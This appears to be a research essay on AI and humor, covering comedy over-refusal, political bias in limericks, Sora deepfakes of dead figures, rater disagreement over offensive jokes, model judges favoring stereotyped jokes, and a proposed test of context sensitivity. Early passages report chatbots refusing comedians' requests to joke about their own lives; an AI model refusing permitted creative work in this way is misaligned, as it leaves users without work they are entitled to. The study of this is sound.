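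The best-known account of over-refusal in comedy is *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In August 2023, they ran workshops at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and online, where 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work tried to write material with ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many found the results bland, and one compared them to cruise-ship comedy from the 1950s.

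Some participants also said that the models' filters kept them from writing about their own lives. One couldn't get a comic monologue about an Asian woman but easily got one about a white man. Mirowski and colleagues argue that such filters can silence the groups they are supposed to protect, because the models can't distinguish an insult from a comedian's joke about her own experience. Kim and colleagues later found a similar pattern in refusals, although the models they tested refused less often when the teller belonged to the mocked group.

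A study with twenty comedians can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The systems they used are also more than three years old. OpenAI labels refusing to write a roast as a violation, which suggests that it has since come to see over-refusal as a fault, but it would take a newer study with comedians to show how much has changed.

The evidence on political bias is equally dated. In early 2023, Robert McGee noticed that ChatGPT seemed to write flattering limericks about liberal American politicians and unflattering ones about conservatives. He expanded his sample to 80 limericks and concluded in *Is ChatGPT Biased Against Conservatives?* that the model was biased in at least some cases.

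This is weak evidence that a politician's party affects the limericks. Politicians differ in many other ways, and someone at the center of a famous scandal will get a ruder limerick whatever their party. McGee also started from a pattern he had already seen in the model's answers, which makes an exaggerated result more likely. There seems to be no comparable study of late-2026 models, so claims that they protect one side deserve skepticism for now.

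### Sora and the dead

When OpenAI launched its Sora video app on September 30, 2025, living people could decide whether others could put them in generated clips, but the app did not require anyone's permission for "historical figures". Users quickly made videos of dead celebrities, including one in which Martin Luther King Jr. made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., wrote that she felt the same about videos of her father. They objected partly on grounds of taste, but also to being made to watch. A stranger who found a clip of Robin Williams harmless could still hurt his daughter by sending it to her.

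On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop generating videos of him while the company strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could also ask OpenAI to block videos of them.

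This was an opt-out, so it depended on somebody noticing and complaining. King has an active estate, but many historical figures have nobody who would know whom to ask. Sora had also produced clips of a living actor, Bryan Cranston, without his permission. On October 20, OpenAI promised stronger protection in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

By March 23, 2026, OpenAI was describing a fuller set of controls. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reported that every Sora video carried visible and invisible signals of its origin, along with metadata in a standard format called C2PA. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was shutting the app down.

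OpenAI's usage policies now prohibit users of any of its services from using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule does not mention satire or specify whether "someone" includes the dead. If it does, a realistic clip of King would seem to break the rule unless his estate can consent for him.

### Agreeing to a face, agreeing to a joke

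A person can easily consent to the use of their face or voice without consenting to a particular joke about them, or the reverse. Their consent to a joke may also cover only a particular audience.

Suppose Pettifer lets her friends put her in generated videos, expecting to see herself on the moon, and one of them makes a clip in which she staggers drunk off the stage. The friend had permission to use her face, but Pettifer never agreed to be shown drunk. Or suppose she approves the written joke about her wrist for a friend's speech, and the friend turns it into a realistic video that she never agreed to.

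The rival's written joke doesn't use her likeness, so a likeness rule can't protect her from it, however cruel it is. King's estate can give or refuse permission based on what his family will tolerate, but nobody can find out whether King himself would have found a joke funny.

### When viewers think it happened

A cartoon of Pettifer flying off the stage into the voters' arms is obviously invented, but viewers could take the same exaggeration in a realistic video as evidence of what she did. If the video showed her drunk, they might believe that too.

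In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it with his millions of followers without saying so. Some of them undoubtedly still got the joke, but Musk's post left out the clearest sign that it was one.

Labels could help by preventing false beliefs and by making an unpleasant scene seem less threatening, as calling a gruesome photograph fake appeared to do in the 2012 humor experiments. The evidence for written satire is fairly encouraging. R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen (2019) tested warnings on false social media posts and found that a label identifying the source as a humor site worked better than a warning from fact-checkers or other users.

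Realistic video may be harder to discount. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated video) of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

Those videos weren't comic, and people may find it easier to dismiss a confession set to circus music. Still, the result suggests that a label on the clip showing Pettifer drunk would not fully protect her reputation. The label could also be lost, because someone can crop out a visible mark and metadata often disappears when people repost a file.

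Labels can also burden satirists. California passed a law in 2024 that would have required parodies such as Kohls's to carry a label in large type. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October, noting that the label would have filled the entire screen of Kohls's video.

### Who should get the benefit of the doubt?

Satirists have good reason to want wide freedom to mock the powerful. Politicians can usually reply, and often have staff to do it. If satire required consent, the people who most deserved it could refuse; the mayor of Elvas, for example, is unlikely to have agreed to be shown as a donkey. An AI company's rule also affects far more people than one cautious editor's, because if its model won't joke about a president, nobody who asks it can get that joke.

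The case for protecting the target of a joke is strongest when the target has little power or the joke isn't about anything they did in public. Satire can damage a reputation even when nobody mistakes it for fact, and a model can produce a hundred versions in the time a person takes to write one. The model may also fail to identify a "local celebrity" in a request as a schoolboy.

These arguments conflict less often than it seems. OpenAI's likeness rule allows the donkey in a suit, since nobody would mistake it for footage of the mayor. A satirist can accuse Pettifer of incompetence in words or with a cartoon, and loses little if a model refuses to fake a video of her drunk. Written satire about what officials do in office should therefore get much more latitude than realistic clips of things that never happened.

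The joke about Pettifer's wrist is harder to judge because she holds public office, but it is mainly about her injury. A model could reasonably ask what the joke is for, though the rival might lie about that.

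## Whose judgment should a model be compared with?

Suppose the rival posts the joke about Councillor Pettifer's wrist. The rival's supporters think it is harmless, 30 percent of the town finds it offensive, Pettifer is hurt, and the site's rules forbid mocking injuries. A model that labels the joke acceptable agrees with the rival's supporters and most of the town, but not with Pettifer or the rules. Whether the model "agrees with humans" therefore depends on whose judgment it is compared with.

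### Twenty people rate a joke

HaHackathon, the dataset that Kim and colleagues drew on, shows how much people disagree. In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) built it from 8,000 short texts from Twitter and 2,000 from a collection of jokes. Twenty Americans, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70, rated each text. They said whether it was meant to be humorous, whether it was generally offensive, and whether it offended them personally or on someone else's behalf. For each yes, they also gave a score from 1 to 5.

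A text counted as generally offensive if it targeted people just for belonging to a group, or if many people would probably take offence. To apply the second criterion, raters had to predict how others would react. The dataset's official offence scores use only the question about general offensiveness, so a model that matches them has partly learned to predict what raters think will offend others.

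The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.74 for whether a text was meant to be humorous, 0.52 for offence and only 0.12 for funniness. Some of the agreement on offence was easy to reach, because 4,246 of the texts had an offence score of zero.

*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) later compared the ratings by age and gender. Men gave somewhat higher humor ratings and women higher offence ratings. When men's and women's average scores for the texts were paired, the men's score was higher in 53 percent of pairs for humor, 47 percent for general offence and 41 percent for personal offence. Each figure would be about 50 percent if the groups did not differ. People over 40 gave higher offence ratings than younger people, contrary to the popular idea that the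 young are the most easily offended.

Women tended to find generally offensive jokes less funny, while men did so only when a joke offended them personally. The link between offence and lower humor ratings grew stronger with age.

Men and women rated a few jokes very differently. In one, the teller claims to help blind children, then explains that "blind" is the verb. On average, women rated it 2.2 for general offence and men rated it 0.17. Men gave the higher rating to a pun about a Jewish pirate whose wife has died, averaging 2.1 compared with 1.0 from women. But the researchers picked these examples from among the largest gaps in thousands of texts, and each text had only about ten raters of each gender, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

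HaHackathon is also a poor guide to jokes like the one about Pettifer. Meaney and colleagues removed tweets about American politics because topical jokes date quickly. The dataset probably still includes jokes about a few real people, since they searched for ones that mention Stevie Wonder and Helen Keller. They acknowledge as a limitation that the raters had no information about who was telling a joke.

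### A majority can hide a split

Suppose twenty people from the same four age groups judge two jokes about Pettifer, one about her wrist and one about her long speeches. The invented numbers in the table show how many people call each joke offensive.

| Age group | Wrist joke | Speech joke |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 26–40 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 41–55 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 56–70 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
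| Everyone | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Majority label | Not offensive | Not offensive |

The two jokes get the same label, but a friend choosing one for a pensioners' lunch should avoid the wrist joke. Average scores can also hide disagreement. A joke averages 1 out of 5 for offence whether everyone gives it a 1 or sixteen people give it 0 and four give it 5.

Five people per group is too few to be sure that a split is real, though. If everyone had a 40 percent chance of taking offence regardless of age, all five people in one age group would still object to about 40 in every thousand jokes.

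Meaney and colleagues challenged other research teams to predict whether people would disagree about how funny a joke was. The best system could tell whether a text was humorous with 98 percent accuracy, but no team predicted disagreement well. Five of the leading teams had an F1 score of 0.624, the same score a program would get by calling every joke controversial, and the winner scored 0.630. Current models are far stronger than those 2021 systems and might do better, but some of the disagreement among twenty people is due to chance, which no model can predict.

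### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of reducing the ratings to one label, researchers can ask a model to predict how they are distributed. For a yes-or-no question, the distribution is just the share of people who say yes. If that share is pᵢ for joke i and the model predicts qᵢ, its average error over n jokes is

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Chance and colleagues used this measure to compare Perspective API, the toxicity scorer, with members of groups that have reclaimed slurs. For each slur, six or nine people judged 100 posts, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't. The percentages in the table come from the study's published counts.

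| Group the slur names | Would report if author is a member (%) | Would report if author is an outsider (%) | Perspective's error, member | Perspective's error, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | 29 | 56 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Women | 41 | 56 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Black people | 24 | 54 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The errors are harder to interpret because the groups of annotators were so small. If exactly half of a community would report a post, the share among six randomly chosen members would differ from one half by about 0.16 on average. An error of 0.14 may therefore be close to the best possible, but an error of 0.42 is far too large to be due to chance.

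These annotators were clearly more lenient toward authors from their own group. They may also have been more lenient when authors aimed a slur at themselves, but the study shows only how often a statistical model used that feature to predict reports, not whether the feature made reporting more or less likely.

### Scoring a model against each group

Researchers can also score a model separately against each group of raters. In the Pettifer example, a model that labels the wrist joke "not offensive" would match the majority in three age groups but not in the oldest group. The 2023 paper *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* describes a dataset that allows this comparison. Its raters, a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and race, rated how offensive Reddit comments were and reported their own backgrounds.

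People within a group can disagree nearly as much as strangers do. In Chance and colleagues' three groups, agreement on whether to report a fellow member's post was low, with an alpha between 0.17 and 0.20. A trans person they interviewed didn't feel entitled to reclaim an anti-gay slur because it seemed to belong to gay men. In another case, two annotators labeled a tweet differently because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

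### Predicting a named audience

A user may want to know how a particular audience, such as the guests at Pettifer's retirement party, will react. Loakman and colleagues recommend research on tailoring humor to audiences, partly because tailoring could reduce the risk of offending them.

The closest recent evidence is about funniness. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that came first in the English and Chinese parts of a joke-writing competition. The system writes 50 candidate jokes for each task, then predicts which one the audience will prefer.

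The researchers based these predictions on people's choices between pairs of jokes. A language model compared the jokes in each pair on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. A simple statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered to a particular audience. The table shows how often it predicted the preferred joke for the audience whose choices it was trained on and for two others. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

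| Learned from | Tested on Reddit users (%) | Tested on paid raters (%) | Tested on Humor Arena visitors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid raters | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena visitors | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The model that learned from Reddit users predicted their choices well, but did little better than chance for the other audiences. However, the audiences also judged different jokes. Visitors to Humor Arena, a website for comparing jokes, saw only one-liners written by AI models. The Reddit-trained model may have failed partly because it had not been trained on jokes like these, so a better test would show every audience the same jokes.

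The system also never had to predict an audience's taste from a description. A model told only that the audience is elderly or female may fall back on a stereotype. Suppose 30 percent of men and 34 percent of women find the Pettifer joke offensive, but a model predicts 15 percent and 60 percent. The model is right that more women find it offensive, but it greatly exaggerates the difference. The gender gaps in HaHackathon are small, so a model that changed its verdict on most jokes when told a rater's gender would probably be making this mistake.

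Research outside humor is mixed on how likely this is. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2023. In one, by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, models approximated the distribution of particular groups' answers. In the other, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions lean toward some groups even when a prompt is meant to steer them toward others. No published study seems to have tested whether a model asked how pensioners would take a joke predicts the reactions of real pensioners or gives a caricature of them.

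### Four possible yardsticks

The right comparison depends on whether the model is giving its own verdict, predicting a reaction or deciding whether to write a joke.

| Yardstick | What it can show | Main weakness | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Whether the joke hurt | She may hide her hurt or not know about other damage | The model's own verdict on harm |
| The intended audience | Whether the joke will amuse or offend the people it is for | They may enjoy cruelty, and other people may see the joke | Predicting a reaction |
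| The general public | How widely people would object | A majority can overlook harm to one person | Predicting the reaction to a public post |
| A written policy | Whether a developer or site allows the joke | The policy may be vague or mistaken | Deciding whether to write |

Pettifer is the best source on how much the joke hurt her, especially since people who tease tend to rate their teasing more favorably than their targets do. But her account can leave out other harm, and it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether the joke was wrong. Researchers who want to check a model's judgments of harm therefore need to know how people treated the target afterwards, as well as how she felt.

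Datasets almost never include the target's own view, but some use annotators who resemble the target. All 19 annotators of the online sexism dataset in *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) were women, and seven of the twelve who answered a survey had been targets of online sexism. They probably notice things that other raters miss, but they would still be onlookers when rating a joke about Pettifer. Most of them were also White and university-educated, so they don't represent all women.

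A model's prediction of how people will react to a joke should be compared with the intended audience's reaction, provided the joke stays with that audience. Once the rival posts it publicly, the town's reaction matters more than his supporters'. But the general public's judgment is a weak standard for harm, because most people don't know Pettifer and lose nothing if the joke hurts her.

A written policy suits deciding whether to write a joke because a developer can publish the policy, apply it to everyone and correct it. People also tend to agree more when they apply a rule than when they report their own feelings. Sharshar and colleagues' annotators followed a guideline and agreed closely about which videos were harmful, though a bad rule can produce agreement just as easily as a good one.

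### Can another model be the yardstick?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. This works well for simple questions, such as whether a response is a refusal. On questions of taste, models may agree with one another but not with people.

Fettach and colleagues tested this with Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a rude or absurd phrase. They took 4,947 rounds in which an online player had chosen the funniest of ten phrases, and had five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) choose from the same ten. Each model played every round twice, with the phrases in a different order each time.

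| Comparison | Same phrase chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice and the person | 10 |
| A model and the person | 13–18 |
| A program that picks generally popular phrases and the person | 19 |
| Two different models | 21–45 |
| The same model on both occasions | 50–63 |

The two models that agreed most often chose the same phrase in 45 percent of rounds. No model matched the person in more than about 18 percent of rounds, so those two must have agreed with each other but not with the person in at least 27 percent. If five models all call the Pettifer joke harmless, they may be making the same mistake, so a researcher shouldn't count them as five independent judges.

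Some of the models' shared preferences have little to do with how well a phrase completes the sentence. Four of the five chose phrases about bodily functions and sex more often than people did, and all five chose phrases about politics or identity less often. The order of the phrases also mattered, with DeepSeek favoring the third phrase and Grok the last. A program given only the topics and positions of the phrases, without the sentence, could predict 17 to 36 percent of a model's choices.

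The low agreement with people is harder to interpret, because only one person played each round. Two people might also choose the same phrase less than 20 percent of the time, in which case the models would be doing about as well as anyone could. The program that picked popular phrases beat every model, but it had learned which phrases were popular from about 84,000 other rounds. The low scores also don't seem to come from the models matching only one group's taste, since the researchers found no substantial differences by gender, race or politics.

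Other studies have found similar problems. In *HumorGen* (2026), a model judge matched the human consensus on 58 percent of 60 pairs of jokes. The three human evaluators agreed on only 32 percent of the pairs, so there was often no clear human preference. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used Oogiri, a Japanese game of improvised funny answers, and found that models' ratings correlated only weakly with people's. The models rated model-written answers about as highly as the best human answers, while people ranked the model-written answers below middling human ones. A developer that used one model to grade another's jokes could easily mistake this bias for an improvement in the jokes.

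*HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models using a model judge, warns that judges trained mostly on Western text may undervalue other cultures' humor. This would be a particular problem for the joke about a friend or a stranger, which Chinese and American students judged differently.

### A judge that prefers stereotypes

A model judge can also give higher humor scores to harmful jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) had six models complete jokes from 10,000 neutral openings and used other models to score the jokes. According to the published abstract, mean humor scores were 10 to 21 percent higher for stereotyped or toxic jokes. An earlier version (Dogra and colleagues, 2025) shows that these figures are the larger gains for individual models. The average gain across the six models was about 6 or 7 percent.

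The humor scores came from a program trained on votes in Reddit's joke forum. Tikhonov and Ivanov's Reddit-trained model hardly predicted other audiences' choices, so a high score may mean only that a joke would do well on Reddit. But a general-purpose language model also rated stereotyped jokes as funnier when it labeled jokes "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious". It called 81 percent of strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 69 percent of jokes without stereotypes. Because it gave most jokes the same label, its ratings aren't much use for choosing between them either.

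People seem to share this preference to a lesser degree. Stereotyped jokes were 11 to 28 percent more common among jokes that the model-based metric marked as funny, and up to 10 percent more common among those that people found funny. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the people had rated satirical headlines from an earlier study, not the same jokes. The human evidence is also limited. The published percentages imply the following counts.

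| Model that wrote the headlines | Stereotyped, among those people found unfunny | Stereotyped, among those people found funny |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 6 of 38 | 9 of 44 |
| GPT-4 | 5 of 55 | 8 of 39 |
| Mistral | 10 of 65 | 8 of 34 |
| Total | 21 of 158 (13%) | 25 of 117 (21%) |

A difference as large as the one in the totals would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. People showed almost no preference regarding toxicity, since 84 percent of the unfunny headlines and 85 percent of the funny ones counted as toxic. Even this comparison means little, because the model that judged toxicity also flagged about 82 percent of the original, serious headlines, probably in reaction to grim news.

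Model judges can also disagree widely about harm, so the measured rate of toxic jokes can depend heavily on which judge a researcher uses. When Dogra and colleagues checked the completed jokes for toxicity, a specialized classifier flagged 71 percent of them on average, while a general-purpose language model flagged 35 percent.

Even a slight preference for stereotypes matters if a developer uses the judge to select jokes. Suppose a model writes five jokes about Pettifer's fall, one of which relies on the idea that women are clumsy, and the developer's software keeps the one the judge scores highest. A judge that scores the sexist joke slightly higher for its stereotype will choose it whenever the five are otherwise about equally funny. If the developer then trains the next model on the winning jokes, that model will learn to write more jokes like them.

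## How could a test show that a model uses the right cues?

A model's offence ratings could closely match people's across a thousand jokes without depending on who told them. The model might have learned only that jokes about disability get high ratings and puns get low ones. Measuring how its ratings change when the same joke appears in different contexts would expose this, but nobody seems to have published a test that does so for all the main variables with jokes about real people. Most of the parts for such a test already exist in research on hiring, moral dilemmas and online comments.

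### How a good score can hide a bad model

In this invented example, two groups of people rate how offensive three jokes about Councillor Pettifer are. One group imagines her telling the jokes, and the other imagines her rival telling them. The last column gives the correlation between each model's six ratings and the people's ratings.

| Who rated the jokes | Pettifer tells them | Her rival tells them | Context shift | Correlation with people |
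|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | +1 | – |
| Model A | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | −1 | 0.83 |

Model A ignores the teller, yet its ratings are always within half a point of people's. Both sets of ratings average 3.5. Multiplying each of people's distances from 3.5 by the model's distance for the same item and adding the results gives 16. The squared distances add up to 17.5 for people and 16 for the model, so the correlation is 16/√(17.5 × 16), or about 0.96. Model B reverses the teller's effect, and its correlation is still 0.83. Both correlations are high because ratings differ by up to four points between jokes, while changing the teller moves each joke's rating by only one.

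Real data can have the same problem. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, collected toxicity judgments of 10,000 online comments, both from people who saw the comment being answered and from people who didn't. About 37 percent of people who saw only a reply mocking someone as a "tattle tale" called it toxic, compared with 80 percent of those who also saw what it answered. But for 66.1 percent of the comments, the share didn't change, so a system that ignored context would lose little accuracy. When the researchers gave Perspective API the earlier comment, its errors clearly shrank only among comments for which the share had shifted by at least 20 percentage points.

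A test should start with a pilot study to find jokes whose ratings depend on context. New raters should then provide the scores used in the test, because some of the jokes whose ratings shifted most in the pilot will have shifted by chance.

### Six variables and one joke

Social scientists use factorial surveys to study several variables together. Each participant rates a few short descriptions, called vignettes, whose details vary independently. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave the same vignettes to people and to eleven language models. One of their four surveys described job applicants who differed in race, gender, education and party registration, and asked how likely the reader would be to hire them. About 500 people completed each survey, and each person rated eight vignettes.

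Applying this method to jokes about a named person would be new. The table shows one way to vary the joke about Pettifer's fall. Both accidents involve her wrist because the joke mentions it.

| Variable | Versions |
|---|---|
| Severity | She bruised her wrist; doctors said she would never use that hand again |
| Time | The next day; two months later; five years later |
| Teller | Pettifer; someone else |
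| Closeness | An old friend of hers; someone she has never met |
| Power | A government minister; a shop assistant |
| Consent | She read the joke beforehand and approved it; nobody asked her |

Closeness, power and consent apply only when someone other than Pettifer tells the joke. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions for other tellers and 2 × 3 = 6 for Pettifer, or 54 in all.

A test that varies a joke's date would need more than two dates, because jokes about Hurricane Sandy seemed to become funnier and then less funny over time. Nautilus' *When Does Dark Humor Stop Being Funny* also explains that, according to benign violation theory, worse events need more distance. The best date for a joke about a bruise may therefore be too early for one about a lost hand.

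Fifty jokes, each about a different invented person, would produce 2,700 vignettes. Collecting four ratings of each vignette would take 1,350 people if everyone rated eight. Nobody should see two versions of the same joke, since comparing them would reveal the purpose of the test. *Toxicity Detection* (2020), an earlier study of 250 comments, similarly never showed anyone the same comment both with and without its context.

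### Four questions about each joke

Each person would rate, from 1 to 7, how funny the joke is, how offensive it is, how hurt Pettifer would be, and how acceptable it would be to share with people who don't know her. Context may affect each rating differently. For example, her consent might make the joke much more acceptable to share without making it any funnier.

One answer can influence the next, because someone who has just called a joke hilarious may not want to call it cruel. Asking each person only one question would avoid this but would take 5,400 people. An option that needs fewer people is to ask a small group a single question each and check whether their ratings differ from everyone else's.

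Separate ratings would also help researchers work out what a model treats as funny. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, people's funniness ratings were most closely linked to how much empathy they saw in an answer, and the models' ratings to novelty. A model that follows this pattern might rate a novel insult as funnier than people would.

### Labels that give the answer away

A vignette can make its facts too obvious to a model. In one of Weeber and colleagues' surveys, people imagined being landlords and rated how likely they would be to invite various applicants to view a property. On a five-point scale, they rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. The basic version of Llama-70B, trained only to continue text, rated trans women 0.18 points lower than men, while the version further trained to follow instructions rated them 0.05 points higher.

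The two versions had the same overall bias score on a different test, although the second may look less prejudiced. That test measures whether models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger socially acceptable answers that models learned in training. They did not test this explanation directly, and it may not apply to every model.

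A model might similarly react to the phrase "without her consent" because it often appears in warnings. To check for this, a test could express each fact in two ways, which seems to be untried for jokes. One vignette would say that Pettifer consented. Another would say that the teller emailed her the joke and she wrote back, "Use it, but tell them I stuck the landing." If consent affects the model's rating only in the first vignette, the model is probably reacting to the word "consented".

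### Measuring each effect

A regression can then estimate how much each fact changes a rating while the others stay the same. For one of the four questions, it could be

Y = β₀ + β₁S + β₂D + β₃(S × D) + β₄C + β₅W + β₆K + β₇T + j + r + e.

Y is the rating. S is 1 if the injury is severe, and D is 1 if the joke comes five years later. C, W and K are 1 if the teller is a stranger, has the more powerful job, or has Pettifer's consent, respectively. If Pettifer tells the joke herself, T is 1 and C, W and K are 0. All six variables are otherwise 0. The term j accounts for some jokes being more offensive or funnier than others, r accounts for some raters being harsher, and e is the remaining error. The two-month date needs its own β₂ and β₃.

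The severity-by-distance term, β₃, is how much the effect of time differs between severe and mild injuries. Waiting five years changes the rating by β₂ for a mild injury and by β₂ + β₃ for a severe one. For funniness ratings, benign violation theory predicts that β₂ is negative and that β₃ is positive and larger in magnitude than β₂.

The experiment about Cara's accidental donation shows why this term is necessary. If D is 1 when she is a stranger, McGraw and colleagues' context shifts of −0.69 for the $50 mistake and +0.47 for the $1,880 one give β₂ = −0.69 and β₃ = 0.47 + 0.69 = 1.16. The two shifts average only −0.11, so without β₃, a model that ignored distance would appear to match people almost perfectly.

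Weeber and colleagues did not include terms like β₃, though they note that adding them would be easy. Estimating β₃ as precisely as a simple effect takes about four times as many ratings, so a small study could easily miss it.

Researchers would fit the equation separately to people's ratings and to each model's ratings, omitting r for the models. Weeber and colleagues also adjusted their margins of error because answers from the same person, or from the same model about the same vignette, are not independent. Without this adjustment, asking a model the same question 200 times would make its results look far more certain than they are.

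### Comparing the effects

A model can agree with people more often overall and still respond differently to the individual factors that affect their judgments. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared people and models on 206 stories from psychology experiments about causes and moral dilemmas. Agreement on the moral stories rose from about 27 percent for a small GPT-3 model to 42 percent for GPT-4, but factors such as whether a death was avoidable still affected the models' judgments quite differently from people's.

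*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) combined such differences into one number for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The formula is

distance = √Σ(bₖ − βₖ)²,

where bₖ is the model's effect for variable k and βₖ is people's. This is convenient for ranking models, but it treats some very different mistakes as equal. If every one of a model's effects is twice as large as people's, its distance from people is exactly the same as that of a model that ignores every variable. The first model overreacts to the right facts, and the second doesn't react at all, so researchers should also report each effect separately.

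Models also differ in how they use rating scales. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) found that context raised the ratings that people, Llama and Phi gave for whether odd sentences make sense. Llama's pattern was almost identical to people's, but with context, Phi gave the top score 18 times as often as Llama. Similarly, a model that changes its rating of a joke from "harmless" to "extremely offensive" whenever the teller is a stranger would be right about the direction of the effect, but its ratings would be a poor measure of how much closeness matters.

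### Things that should make no difference

The test also needs changes that should not affect the verdict, such as the color of the curtains in the meeting hall. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made changes like this to 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts of four older models. But the models also gave a different verdict 4 to 13 percent of the time when given the same post again, so the edits may have had little or no effect of their own.

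The same comparison would work for jokes. Researchers can ask a model about the same vignette several times, then change the curtains, and then change Pettifer's consent. Changing her consent should affect the answer clearly more than repeating the question does, while changing the curtains should have no more effect than repetition.

Paraphrases need more care because a new wording can suggest new facts. Retelling the Reddit posts from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3 percent of the verdicts. Some of those changes might be reasonable, since people may also judge a story differently when a bystander tells it. To find out, researchers should show the paraphrases to people too. If people's ratings don't change but the model's do, the model is too sensitive to wording.

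The format of the question mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict before an explanation, asked for the explanation first, or let the model answer freely. A model gave the same verdict all three ways in only 35.7 percent of cases. Researchers who use only one format could therefore mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the joke.

Sauter and Schirmer partly addressed this problem by using three forms of each question, reversing the order of the answers, and repeating each combination ten times, which gave 60 answers per dilemma. Reversing the order is also worthwhile for humor tests, because Fettach and colleagues found that models favor answers in certain positions. But Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test the effect of changing irrelevant details, so part of the shifts they measured could be a reaction to the text changing at all.

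### New people and new events

A model may also have seen the joke before, along with people's reactions to it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six models with ordinary people on published moral scenarios. Judges rated four of the models better than people at identifying the morally important facts, and none significantly worse. But when the researchers wrote new scenarios from unpublished material and included irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

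The new scenarios were both unfamiliar and full of distractions, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. A test could separate the two effects by using old and new jokes, each with and without irrelevant details. The new jokes should be about people and events that became known only after the model's training data ends. Researchers would also have to turn off web search so that the model couldn't look up how people reacted to the jokes.

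Invented names can show whether a model relies on what it has learned about a celebrity. Researchers could take a joke about a famous politician, give the politician an invented name, and state the relevant facts, including that the politician is famous. If the model's ratings of the joke change a lot but people's ratings stay about the same, the model may have been relying on the name. It would be best to test each joke with several invented names, because a single name can suggest a particular gender or ethnicity.

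### Letting the model ask

Sometimes the best response to a joke is to ask for more context. The Reddit forum has a standard label for posts that need more information, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models use it. Kilov and colleagues also had judges assess which facts a model said it still needed.

Researchers could test models on jokes by leaving out one fact at a time. If a vignette doesn't say who told the joke about Pettifer's wrist, a good model should ask. If the answer is Pettifer, the model's offence rating should fall about as much as people's ratings do. This proposed test needs two safeguards. Some vignettes should include every important fact, so that a model can't do well by always asking for more. People should also be able to ask, since they may be happy to judge a mild joke without knowing who told it.

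### How well could any model do?

No model can match people's average ratings perfectly, because the averages depend partly on who happened to take part. Researchers can estimate the best possible score by splitting the raters at random into two halves. They average each half's ratings of every vignette, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages, r. Because each half contains only half the raters, r underestimates how reliable the full group is. The usual correction is

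reliability = 2r / (1 + r),

and the highest correlation that a perfect model could expect is the square root of the reliability.

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places in images seemed, with about seven ratings per image. Across 2,000 random splits of the ratings, the two halves correlated at 0.356. This implies a reliability of 0.525 for the full set, so the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with the ratings is about 0.72 (the published figure is 0.74). The model's correlation was 0.262, about a third of that ceiling, so noisy ratings cannot explain most of its errors.

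Human ratings become more reliable with more raters, which raises the highest agreement a model can be expected to reach with them. *The Grounding Gap*, a 2026 study of how people and models understand concepts, had about 30 raters per concept. Reliability was 0.92 across 1,000 random splits of the raters, and a separate formula gave nearly the same value.

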